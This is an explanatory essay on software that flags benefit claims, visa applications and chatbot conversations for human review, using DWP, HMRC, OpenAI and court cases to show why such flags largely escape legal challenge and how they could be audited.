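# When AI Flags Cases for Human Review: Why the Flag Escapes Challenge and How It Could Be Audited

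## What it means for AI to flag a case and a human to decide it

Many organisations receive thousands or millions of cases, such as benefit claims, visa applications, tax returns and online conversations, which is far more than their staff can examine. Software now often selects which ones get a close look. A statistical model scores each case and flags those with high scores, then an official or employee examines each flagged case and decides what to do. The organisation can truthfully say that a person made the decision, although software chose who would be examined.

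### From score to decision

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay. A new claimant who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for an advance and repay it monthly. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, checks these requests for fraud with a machine learning model, which is software trained on past requests to identify details that tended to go with fraud. DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a four-stage process.

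1. Score. The model takes in details of the claim as the request arrives and puts out a probability that the request is fraudulent. No person acts at this stage, although people chose the data and built the model beforehand.
2. Flag. The system refers high-risk requests to a member of staff. It does so, according to Counsel's *Good decision making*, an article in a magazine for barristers, when the score passes a threshold. Again no person acts on the individual case, but somebody had to choose the threshold.
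3. Review. A DWP employee, the reviewer, looks at all the available and relevant information.
4. Final decision. The same employee approves or declines the advance. In other systems the reviewer passes the case on and somebody else takes this step.

DWP does not tell its reviewers when the model has referred a request, and it mixes in some control cases that the model rated low-risk. Many other systems show reviewers the flag, which invites automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence.

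Most requests that stay below the threshold never reach a human decision-maker. The exceptions are requests that another fraud control picks out and those in the random sample of low-risk cases. The DWP states in its record that there is "no automated decision making", yet it compares the waiting time for flagged requests with that for requests "approved automatically". The two statements are compatible if the first means only that the model never refuses anybody.

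A triage flag marks a case for human review without proposing an outcome, so a reviewer who clears the case has not overruled anything. In full automation, by contrast, the system's output takes effect without a person intervening, as when a payment stops because a score crosses a threshold. Other systems recommend an outcome, such as "refuse", which an official then adopts or rejects.

Some flags do even less than that. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a tool that searches claimants' messages to their case managers for words suggesting a risk of harm and highlights the likely ones in red. Staff still read every message, about two million a month, so a missed flag causes a delay but a person still sees the message. The department calls this "prioritisation rather than decision making", which is accurate here but less so where unflagged cases never reach a person.

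### Where organisations use it

Visa offices were early users of systems that flag cases for human review. Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor, and officials gave more scrutiny to applicants at the higher levels. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, recounts how two civil society organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory. The Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", then dropped it in August 2020 before a court could hear the case. Palmiotto notes that such systems are also used to detect tax fraud and asylum seekers without valid documents, and discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk assessment that did not itself make the decisions contributed to thousands of families falling into debt. The Dutch government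 resigned over the affair in 2021. Banks that monitor payments for money laundering, as well as some border agencies and child protection services, also use software to raise alerts that staff then look into.

AI companies now do the same with their own users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems scan ChatGPT activity for signs of violence and other breaches of its rules, and that trained staff assess what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation. The staff may dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for further investigation. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. The chain of decisions is longer than in the benefits case, because the most serious ones, such as whether to arrest or charge someone, are made by public authorities who never saw the original score.

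OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company did not disclose how many conversations its systems had flagged to produce those referrals, or how many of the referrals led to charges. An earlier referral reached Brazil through the FBI, and the authorities there held a man for 54 days on an accusation that he had discussed killing his son and attacking police officers. His lawyer denies the man's guilt and argues that OpenAI passed on only what the user typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the people who made the later decisions were working from an incomplete record of the conversation.

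### How often a flag is right

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the problem the system is looking for. For the journal-message tool, that is the share of messages that are urgent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the problem, and recall is the share of all problem cases that the system flags. A false positive is a flagged case without the problem. DWP reports that the tool had a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% in 2024.

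So the tool catches about four in five urgent messages, and about 85 of every 100 flags are false positives. That sounds like a bad tool, but the base rate explains most of it. DWP's training data held roughly one urgent message for every hundred others (and since the others were only a sample, urgent messages may be rarer still in practice). Take 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are urgent:

- The tool flags 797 of the urgent messages and misses 203.
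- For precision to come out at 15.3%, it must flag about 5,200 messages in all, so about 4,400 flags are false.
- Those 4,400 come out of 99,000 harmless messages, which makes the tool wrong about only 4.5% of them.

In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)),

where the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags. If one message in ten were urgent, the same tool with the same error rates would have a precision of about 67%. Fraud, violence and child abuse are all rare relative to the number of cases that organisations screen for them, so a fairly accurate system can still produce mostly false flags.

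Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually produces more false positives, while raising it flags fewer people who have done nothing wrong but misses more real cases. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false flag does compared with a missed case, and on how many reviewers there are. A false flag on a journal message takes a moment of a case manager's time, but one on a benefit claim also harms the claimant.

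All these figures also depend on who decided which cases really had the problem. Staff labelled the journal messages before the tool existed, and they looked only at messages containing certain key words, so some urgent messages were probably counted as harmless and the true recall may be lower than 79.7%. For advances, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same fraud model, counts a referral as correct when the reviewer refused the payment. This measures how often the reviewer agreed with the model, which equals precision only if the reviewers are right.

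### Why organisations sort cases at all

There is a good case for triage. DWP argues that it cannot leave advances unchecked while people try to steal from the system, and that demanding full evidence from everybody would slow down every honest claimant. The department used to demand something similar of everybody, requiring all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. If it checks only some claimants, it needs a way to choose them, and without a model it would have to do so at random or on staff hunches.

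Random checks spread the burden evenly but are inefficient. DWP compared the requests its model flagged in 2024–25 with a random control sample, and reviewers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among the flagged ones. Suppose random checks would find fraud in 2% of requests (an invented figure, since the ratio alone does not give either rate). Finding 100 fraudulent requests would then take 5,000 random checks, 4,900 of them on honest people. With the model, it would take about 1,720 checks, about 1,620 of them on honest people. This benefits claimants as well as the department, but unlike random checks, the model places the remaining burden repeatedly on people whose claims happen to resemble fraudulent ones.

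An official who picks files by instinct may be as biased as any model, and usually leaves no data that a statistician could test. Before DWP automated the flagging of urgent messages, staff did it by hand, which took more than 24 hours.

The fraud model's benefit is less clear than the ratio suggests. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to Parliament from the department's most senior official, puts the direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff rejected. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the model scores almost a million requests a year. On those numbers, staff reject roughly one scored request in 400 after the model flags it. Schofield credits the department's controls as a whole with preventing much more fraud indirectly. But the base rate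 of fraud is an estimate because, as Schofield concedes, DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent.

An organisation can have good reason to triage cases by score and still have a duty to explain how it selects them.

### What escapes challenge

An organisation can give a reasonable answer about the flag and another about the final decision without explaining why it reviewed one person and not another. If asked to justify the flag, it can say that the flag is not a decision, because it only sent a file to a colleague and changed nobody's rights. Lawyers call such a step a preparatory act, and courts usually decline to review one on its own. If asked about the final decision, the organisation can point to what the reviewer found.

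Suppose two claimants make the same mistake on their forms. The model flags one of them, the reviewer finds the mistake, and she loses her advance. The other is paid the same day. If the refusal is correct on the facts, an appeal that examines only those facts will fail, even though her grievance is about being selected for review. The legal scholars Reuben Binns and Michael Veale raised a problem of this kind in 2021. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing their article in Jotwell, wrote that perhaps their most significant point was that European data protection law focuses on the last decision in a chain and neglects the automated steps that shaped it.

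Claimants who apply for advances can contest the final decision but not the selection of their case for review. They can appeal payment decisions in the ordinary way, and a claimant whom DWP wrongly refuses can win the money back, but according to the DWP record there is "no distinct process for the model". This is the weak form of the problem. Critics sometimes describe a strong form, in which neither the flag nor the final decision is open to challenge, but that is false for advances.

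OpenAI's referrals come closer to the strong form. Users can appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, but OpenAI mentions no appeal against a flag or a referral to the police in its account of the process. A suspect can still fight the case in court once the authorities act, as the Brazilian man's lawyer is doing.

The weak form matters most to people whom the reviewer clears. When the reviewer catches a false positive, the decision goes in the person's favour, so there is nothing to appeal. The DWP assessment found that in 2024–25, claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have their request flagged, but the flags on them were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. Many of these older claimants therefore went through a fraud check, had their advance approved and had no grounds for complaint. The median delay for approved requests was only one day,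 but the median does not show how long the worst-affected claimants waited for money they needed urgently. The harm may be greater outside advances. Public Law Project (2024), a legal charity, alleged in a letter threatening legal action that DWP had suspended payments on some flagged Universal Credit claims before anybody reviewed them.

Somebody other than the claimant can sometimes investigate how claims are selected. The IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of European citizens, did so after reports that the advances model discriminated by nationality. It accepted, based on classified information from DWP, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, and closed the matter (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). Yet DWP's statistics show that the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Both can be true,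 because other details of a claim may vary with nationality. A claimant cannot find out from the public record which details those are, because DWP withholds the model's design and most of its data.

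## How a case is scored and sent to a reviewer

People settle how a system scores, flags and queues cases before any claim arrives, and their choices largely determine who gets a flag.

### From past cases to a score

Most flagging models learn from old cases. Developers give the software a file in which each case has its details, called features, and a label that records how the case turned out. The label is the target, meaning the thing the model learns to predict. In one common design, logistic regression, the model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a total z, and converts z into a probability:

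score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

Training means adjusting the weights until the scores fit the old labels as closely as possible. A claim with z = −3.5 scores about 3%. If it also has a feature that adds 1.2 to the total, such as a recently opened bank account, the score triples to about 9%. (The figures and the bank account are invented.)

Nobody has a complete list of fraudulent claims, so the label a model learns to predict is always a stand-in for fraud. DWP describes the target of its advances model only as "based on historic Advances outcome data", and an outcome is what staff decided at the time. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the department trained the first version on past claimant data and fraud referrals. A referral records a suspicion, so a model trained on referrals partly learns whom staff used to suspect. If staff checked some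 groups more than others, the records are skewed.

### Where to put the threshold

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, of which 3,000 are wrong. Its model flags the 5,000 claims with the highest scores, and 1,500 of those are wrong, so precision is 30% and recall is 50%. The other 1,500 errors are among the 95,000 unflagged claims, where the agency cannot see them. Checking 5,000 claims at random would have found about 150 errors, a tenth as many as the model found. But 3,500 of the 5,000 people the model flags have correct claims.

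The agency can flag more claims or fewer by moving the threshold. The figures below, also invented, show a typical pattern.

| Claims flagged | Errors found | Correct claims flagged | Errors missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 900 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 45% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 30% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 67% |
| 20,000 | 2,400 | 17,600 | 600 | 12% | 80% |

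Raising the number of flags from 5,000 to 10,000 finds 500 more errors and puts 4,500 more people with correct claims through a review. The next 10,000 flags find only 400 errors, a rate of 4%, hardly better than the 3% expected from random checks.

In principle the agency could choose the threshold by weighing the two kinds of mistake. Let m be the harm of missing an error and h the harm of flagging a correct claim. A claim with probability p of being wrong is worth flagging when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × h, which is the same as

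p > h ÷ (h + m).

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false flag, the threshold should be 10%. This works only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 10% of the claims scored at 10% are wrong.

The number of reviewers can determine the threshold instead. Suppose the agency has 25 reviewers who each get through 200 cases a month. It can review the 5,000 highest-scoring claims, so the threshold is the score of the 5,000th, say 15%. That is the right threshold only if a missed error is nearly six times as bad as a false flag, and the agency may never have considered whether it is. If ten reviewers leave, the agency can review only 3,000 claims and the threshold rises. A claim that would have been reviewed last month now passes without review, although nothing about the claim has changed. DWP has not published the threshold for advances or how it chose it.

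### The queue and the reviewer's screen

An agency that scores all its claims in one batch can rank them and take the top 5,000. DWP's advances model refers cases in real time, so it has to flag or pass each request as it comes in. A busy day can produce more flags than staff can clear, and someone then has to decide which cases to review first. Taking the highest scores first finds errors sooner, but people with borderline scores, who are the most likely to have correct claims, then wait longest for a review, and for their money if payment is on hold. An agency could instead take cases in order of arrival, by the amount of money at stake or by how badly the claimant needs it.

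Agencies also differ in what they show the reviewer. The screen may display the score, a reason such as "earnings do not match tax records", only a flag or, as with advances, nothing. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove, describes this last practice and concludes that "the algorithm does not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review". Hiding the score protects against that kind of influence, but it cannot undo the effect of selection, because claimants can lose money over what is in their files only if someone opens them.

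### Written rules and learned models

Software can also flag cases without machine learning, by applying a rule that an official has written. For example, a rule might send a claim to review if declared earnings differ from tax records by more than £50 a month. Counsel describes British systems of this type, which highlight discrepancies between DWP's data and other agencies' data. Counsel also describes a tool that gives every Housing Benefit recipient a risk score.

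When a rule flags a case, the reason is the condition the case met, and a claimant who learns that reason can respond to it. But a rule catches only the patterns its author thought of, and it treats everyone who meets the condition alike. A learned model can combine dozens of weak signs that no official would have thought to write down. This makes its flags hard to explain, because there may be no single feature that accounts for the score. Retraining the model can also change who gets flagged without anyone deciding on a new policy.

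A rule can still do a great deal of damage. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, and in 2025 it used flight records to look for recipients who had left the country. *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Dunton, 2026) describes what went wrong. In a successful pilot in 2024, staff first checked payroll records to see whether the parent still had a job in Britain. For the full launch in August 2025, HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned on and used temporary staff instead. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning. The flight records were also incomplete, so a parent who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland appeared never to have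 returned.

HMRC restored the early payroll check in March 2026 and now gives claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends anything. The flight data had not changed between the pilot and the launch, but a staffing problem had removed the payroll check, which filtered out the false flags.

### What a flag leaves out

By the time a flag reaches a reviewer, several choices have disappeared from view:

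- The target. A model that looks for fraud flags different people from one that looks for any overpayment, and different people again from one that also looks for underpayments.
- The threshold, which decides how many people with correct claims the agency is willing to examine for each error it finds.
- The data. HMRC had records of people leaving but not of everybody coming back.
- Exclusions. The pilot for Child Benefit screened out parents with a current British job. An agency may also exclude anybody it reviewed recently, and without such an exclusion a claimant who has just been through a review will tend to score high again if her circumstances stay the same.

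Re-examining a flag months later requires the version of the model that produced it, the claim's details at the time, the score, the threshold and any reason the system gave. Often the agency keeps only the outcome of the review. The version matters because a retrained model may score the same claim differently, and DWP retrains the advances model when its performance drops or a fairness assessment finds disparities. Hiding the flag from the reviewer also makes it harder to re-examine, because the reviewer's notes cannot mention it.

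The Child Poverty Action Group's guide *DWP's Targeted Case Review* notes that DWP does not record how long it takes to contact claimants whose cases are under review.

### What a flag can do before anyone decides

The mildest consequence is delay, such as the typical one-day wait for advances, which DWP's other fraud controls also cause. The claimant may also have to send in bank statements, tenancy papers or proof of identity, and an incomplete reply can create a problem with a claim that had none. Suspension is much more serious, because the claimant loses income before anybody has found anything wrong. Compensation does little to make up for it. By the end of April 2026, Dunton reports, HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 of the families affected by the Child Benefit suspensions, about £63 each.

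A person can also face repeated reviews. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) follows a 64-year-old Universal Credit claimant in Bristol. A review that began in August 2024 lasted eleven months and ended with a demand that she repay nearly £2,000. DWP opened another within three months, although it is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. It apologised when she complained, but restarted that review in March 2026, finished it on 20 May and opened another on 12 November. Her doctor had warned the department that she was at risk of suicide. Later in November, DWP told her there would be no more reviews.

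Disability News Service does not report how DWP selected her claim, so the case is not evidence about any model, but it does show how much harm a review can do whatever its result. A complaints body upheld her complaints that DWP gave her wrong advice on service charges and failed to respond when she asked to speak to its welfare team. Neither finding addressed why the department kept choosing her, and she could only guess that she was "an easy target".

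### The Universal Credit advances model

DWP built the model after it let people apply for advances online and received about 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million. Schofield compares this with estimates of £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. The department says the model helped to more than halve the problem.

The timing makes it hard to credit the model with much of the fall. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reports in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) that DWP has used the model since May 2022, after the first of those two financial years had ended. Other accounts put its first use somewhat earlier. The definitions also changed between the estimates, and the ranges overlap. The model's direct savings, under £5 million in three years, are also much smaller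 than the fall. The model may have deterred some fraudsters, but nobody has measured that. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, asked the department whether the savings exceeded what it had spent on the tool and did not get a clear answer.

DWP's main evidence that the model works is that the fraud rate among flagged requests was 2.9 times the rate in its control sample. The department says it made up the sample by combining random selections of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". Presumably it took the same fraction of each group, or reweighted the results, so that the sample reflects all requests. The sample cannot have been half low-risk and half high-risk, because its fraud rate would then be at least half that of the flagged group, and the ratio could not exceed 2.

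On that reading, 2.9 is the model's precision divided by the base rate, which statisticians call lift. The model in the 100,000-claim example has a lift of 10. With a lift of 2.9, its 5,000 flags would contain 435 errors instead of 1,500. Lift also gives recall, because

recall = lift × share of cases flagged.

If the advances model flagged 5% of requests, it would catch about 15% of the fraud. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual share because DWP withholds how widely it uses the model.

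The department's fairness analysis compares groups on how often the model flags them and how often a flag ends in refusal. A figure of 1 means the two groups have equal rates.

| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of a flag | Relative chance that a flag ends in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
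| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP treats a result as good when both figures are on the same side of 1. The department concedes that the model does badly on this test for claimants over 45. A group that gets more flags, with a smaller share of them correct, must also get more false flags. For claimants aged 55 to 65, the rate of false flags per request is at least 2.8 times that of the comparison group. The rate is far higher still for claimants over 65, with flags 49 times as likely, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

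Couples pass the same test, though they probably should not. The model flags them almost as often as single claimants, yet a flag on a couple is only about a quarter as likely to end in refusal. DWP calls this consistent because both ratios are below 1, but the test does not measure how far below 1 they are.

The nationality figures are harder to interpret. The National Audit Office concludes that the model refers too many non-UK nationals, but reviewers refuse flagged requests from UK and non-UK nationals at almost the same rate. One would expect this either if fraud really were more common among requests made in the name of non-UK nationals or if reviewers shared the model's mistakes. The refusal rates cannot show which explanation is right because they are based on the reviewers' own judgements.

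DWP could test for disparities only by age, one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. An earlier internal analysis had also reported disparities by disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In evidence to Parliament quoted by Trendall, Amnesty International argues that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The department considers the concerns minimal and the model proportionate, but has promised to retrain it.

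### Targeted Case Reviews

Advances are a small part of the benefit system. A much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, checks Universal Credit claims already in payment. It grew from seven staff in February 2022 to thousands by early 2025, including about 2,600 who worked for a contractor. PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reports that the government has extended the programme to 2031 and added similar reviews of Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners.

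DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that staff completed about 1.15 million reviews up to March 2025 and found something incorrect in 243,600 (21%), counting underpayments as well as overpayments. They found nothing wrong in the other 906,000 or so. The share with something incorrect fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third, while the number of reviews rose from about 24,000 a year to 924,000. This is consistent with DWP working down a ranked list, as in the threshold table, but less experienced staff or a real fall in errors could also have lowered the share.

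It is unclear whether the targeting beats chance. When DWP checked a random sample of claims for its 2024–25 fraud and error statistics, 24% were incorrect, against 20% in the targeted reviews that year. The department replies that the two figures are not comparable, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for larger ones. This is a fair point, and the reviews may well find more money per case, but the public still has no like-for-like comparison. DWP could provide one by applying the same definition of error to both. It does have a random sample here, unlike for advances, and uses it to estimate how much it overpays. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts that at 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26.

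The department is now testing whether AI can choose the cases. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported the test on 19 November 2026. DWP gave an assurance that staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. The 21% applies to the older selection methods, so it does not measure the new model's precision. DWP keeps the selection criteria confidential, as it does most details of the advances model, arguing that disclosure would help fraudsters.

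Four weeks before that report, DWP answered a parliamentary question from Ben Spencer, an opposition MP. He had asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved justified, and how the rates differed between protected groups. DWP replied in *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026) that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures.

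The word "directly" matters here. The advances model refers requests to an employee who decides whether to pay, and Targeted Case Review checks whether claims are accurate. If "fraud investigation" means only the formal inquiry that may follow, the answer is correct for both. But DWP could have supplied some of what Spencer asked for, since it had already published relative referral and refusal rates by age for the advances model. By treating the flag as less than a referral for investigation, the department avoided accounting for it.

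For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review. They question whether the process can stay fair as it grows to cover millions. In September 2026, the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School followed with *Millions Reviewed*, a report on how to make the reviews fairer, which appears on the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* page.

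### Food assistance in the United States

Some US states use AI to flag errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income people buy food. The federal government has traditionally paid for the benefits while the states decide who qualifies. Under the federal budget law of July 2025, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits, starting in fiscal year 2028. This could cost a large state hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so states have a strong reason to find errors before federal auditors count them.

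The target here is error rather than fraud. The official rate adds overpayments to underpayments, and many of the mistakes are the agency's own. States also have better training data than DWP has for advances, because they must review a random sample of cases every month. The sample is small, but a model trained on it does not depend on whom caseworkers suspected in the past.

The incentive is worse when a household's eligibility is in doubt. The payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits, so wrongly turning a family away does not raise it. A caseworker who responds to a flag by demanding more documents, then closes the case when they don't arrive, may lower the state's error rate even if the family was entitled to benefits.

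## Why courts rarely review the flag

A family that loses its food assistance after a flag can ask for a hearing, because closing a case is a final decision. But the family can rarely get a court to rule on the flag itself, before or after the closure. The rule that courts review final decisions rather than preparatory acts is much older than the software, and most countries have some version of it.

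Courts have good reasons to wait for the agency's final decision. An agency takes many steps in each case, and if people could sue over every one, a single claim might produce several lawsuits before anyone knew whether the claimant would lose anything. Many of those lawsuits would prove pointless because the reviewer cleared the case. Waiting also lets the agency correct its own mistakes and gives the court a complete record. But these reasons hold only if a flaw in an early step either disappears or is still visible at the end. A bad flag may do neither, because the person has gone through a review she should not have faced, yet the decision that follows looks sound.

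### The American test for final action

In the United States, people can generally sue a federal agency only over "final agency action". The usual test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The federal wildlife agency had issued an opinion that running a water project in Oregon and California would endanger two species of fish, and ranchers and irrigation districts that wanted the water sued. Under the test, an action is final if

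- it completes the agency's decision-making and is not merely tentative, and
- it determines rights or obligations, or has legal consequences.

The opinion passed because it was the wildlife agency's last word, and the project's operators risked penalties for harming the fish if they ignored its conditions.

A typical flag meets neither requirement. The agency wants a review because it has not yet reached a decision, and the flag does not change how much money the claimant is entitled to. She may suffer delay and worry, but courts do not normally count these as legal consequences.

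In *Federal Trade Commission v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an agency step much like a flag. In 1973 the Commission, which enforces competition law, issued a complaint stating that it had "reason to believe" eight oil companies had broken the law. Standard Oil of California argued that the Commission had no such reason and was yielding to political pressure over fuel shortages. The Court refused to review that claim before the proceedings ended. It treated the complaint as a threshold finding that the matter deserved further inquiry, and held that the burden and expense of mounting a defense did not make the complaint a final action. Lower courts have applied the same reasoning even earlier in the process. In a case about fire sprinklers (reproduced on FindLaw), a district court held that a safety regulator's investigation was not final action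 either.

The Court assured Standard Oil that it could still raise its objection later. The complaint would merge into the Commission's decision on the merits, and an appeal court could then consider whether the Commission should have issued the complaint. But the justices declined to say what should happen if the final order was well supported and the complaint was not. A claimant is in that position when a bad flag leads a reviewer to a real mistake on her form. No court answered that question in the oil case, because the Commission dropped the complaint in 1981, after eight years, and the companies had no order to appeal.

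A flag that does more than prompt a review may be easier to challenge in court. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the census report the Secretary of Commerce sends to the President, who uses it to allocate seats in Congress, was not final because the President could still order changes. The Court contrasted this with laws under which an agency's finding automatically triggers a result. By that reasoning, a flag that stops a payment as soon as the score crosses a threshold has a much better chance of counting as final than one that sends a file to a colleague.

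A classification can also be final if its consequences are significant enough. In *Army Corps v. Hawkes* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court let a peat-mining company challenge an official determination that its land contained protected waters, although nobody had ordered the company to do anything. A favourable determination would have shielded the company from government enforcement for five years, and the unfavourable one denied it that protection. People whose claims a fraud model doesn't flag rarely get a similar guarantee, since the agency can usually check the claims later.

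It is less clear what a court should do about a reviewer who is free to disagree with the flag but almost never does. In *Bennett*, the operators of the water project could in theory have disregarded the wildlife opinion, but the Court gave weight to how strongly the opinion constrained them in practice. A claimant could try the same argument by showing that reviewers nearly always follow the flag, but she would need the agency's figures to do so.

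### Choosing whom to pursue

American courts are also reluctant to second-guess an agency's choice of targets, even once there is a final decision to review. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), a manufacturer ordered to stop illegal pricing asked for a delay until the Commission had dealt with competitors who did the same thing. The Supreme Court left that choice to the Commission unless it clearly abused its discretion. This makes it harder for a claimant to challenge the loss of her advance on the grounds that someone with the same mistake on his form got paid.

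*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) concerned the opposite complaint, that an agency had failed to act. Prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce the law unless a statute gives them a standard to apply. The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide where its limited staff will do the most good, and that it does not use its coercive power against anybody when it declines to act.

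Strictly, this presumption protects the decision to leave a case unflagged. A taxpayer who thinks the threshold is too high, or that the model misses wealthy cheats, will struggle to force an agency to examine more people. The presumption does not apply in the same way to a person who is flagged, because when the agency acts against someone, that action gives a court something to review. But the argument about limited staff applies equally to flagged and unflagged cases, and an agency can use it to defend nearly any method of selection.

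The Constitution still forbids an agency to choose people by race or religion, but such a violation is hard to prove. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), black defendants facing federal charges of dealing crack cocaine in Los Angeles said that the government had selected them by race. They asked for its records, pointing out that the defendant was black in all 24 such cases the local public defender's office had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough to obtain the records. The defendants first needed some evidence that the government could have prosecuted similar people of other races and had not. To win their claim, they would also have had to prove a discriminatory purpose.

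Suppose a legal aid office finds that all 24 of its clients flagged by a benefit model belong to one ethnic minority. Under *Armstrong*, that would not be enough. The office would also have to find unflagged people from other groups who had made similar claims with similar errors. Nobody has looked for errors in the unflagged cases, so the agency's records will list those people as honest claimants. When prosecutors let suspects go, there is at least some record of them, such as arrest reports or charges under state law, whereas a triage system leaves only scores, which the agency holds.

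The requirement to prove discriminatory purpose is just as hard to meet, because a model can flag one group far more often than another without anyone intending it. Some statutes prohibit unjustified differences in effect, and claimants who can use one have an easier case.

### Preparatory acts in Europe and Canada

The leading European case is *IBM v Commission* (1981). In 1980 the European Commission sent IBM a statement of objections, which sets out suspected breaches of competition law and invites a reply. IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul it. The Court refused, holding that people can challenge only an act that has binding legal effects and distinctly changes their legal position. In a procedure with several stages, that is normally the final measure, not a provisional one that prepares for it. If people could challenge provisional measures, the judges would have to rule on arguments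 that the Commission had not yet considered.

The Court made an exception for preparatory steps that conclude a separate procedure. It also held, much as the American judges did in the oil case, that a company could raise defects in a preparatory step when challenging the final decision.

*IBM* governs acts of the EU's own institutions, while national agencies answer mainly to national courts, many of which apply a similar rule. Some systems involve both. ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need a visa, is an example that Palmiotto describes. The system checks each application against databases, a watchlist and risk profiles. If it finds nothing, it issues the authorisation automatically. A hit sends the application to officials in one of the member states, who decide whether to refuse it. A refused traveller can appeal against that state's decision, but people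 elsewhere wrote the risk profile that produced the hit. (The EU's top court took a broader view of what counts as a decision in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, but that was under data protection law.)

In Canada, visa applicants have directly challenged the use of software to sort applications in court. The immigration department uses statistical models to sort visitor visa applications. The models can mark the simplest ones as eligible without an officer's assessment, while officers make the refusals. Officers have also used Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that shows the details of many applications on one screen and can display risk indicators.

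In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant for a work permit argued that the refusal was unreasonable because it relied on artificial intelligence in the Chinook software. The Federal Court judge accepted that software had assembled some of the input but found that a visa officer had made the decision. The judge said the court's task was to decide whether that decision was reasonable on the record, whether or not anyone had used AI, and that doing otherwise would put process above substance.

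This is a defensible view of what judicial review is for. A court can still set aside a refusal if a tool encourages officers to process applications in bulk and give stock reasons that ignore the evidence. But an applicant has no argument under this approach if her file went to the slower queue because of her nationality and she then received a careful and reasonable refusal.

### Why an appeal seldom reaches back to the flag

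So both American and European courts have said that people may be able to challenge a bad preliminary step when they challenge the final decision. This rarely works for flags, partly because courts usually ask whether a procedural mistake could have changed the outcome. English courts must even refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the mistake, except in cases of exceptional public interest.

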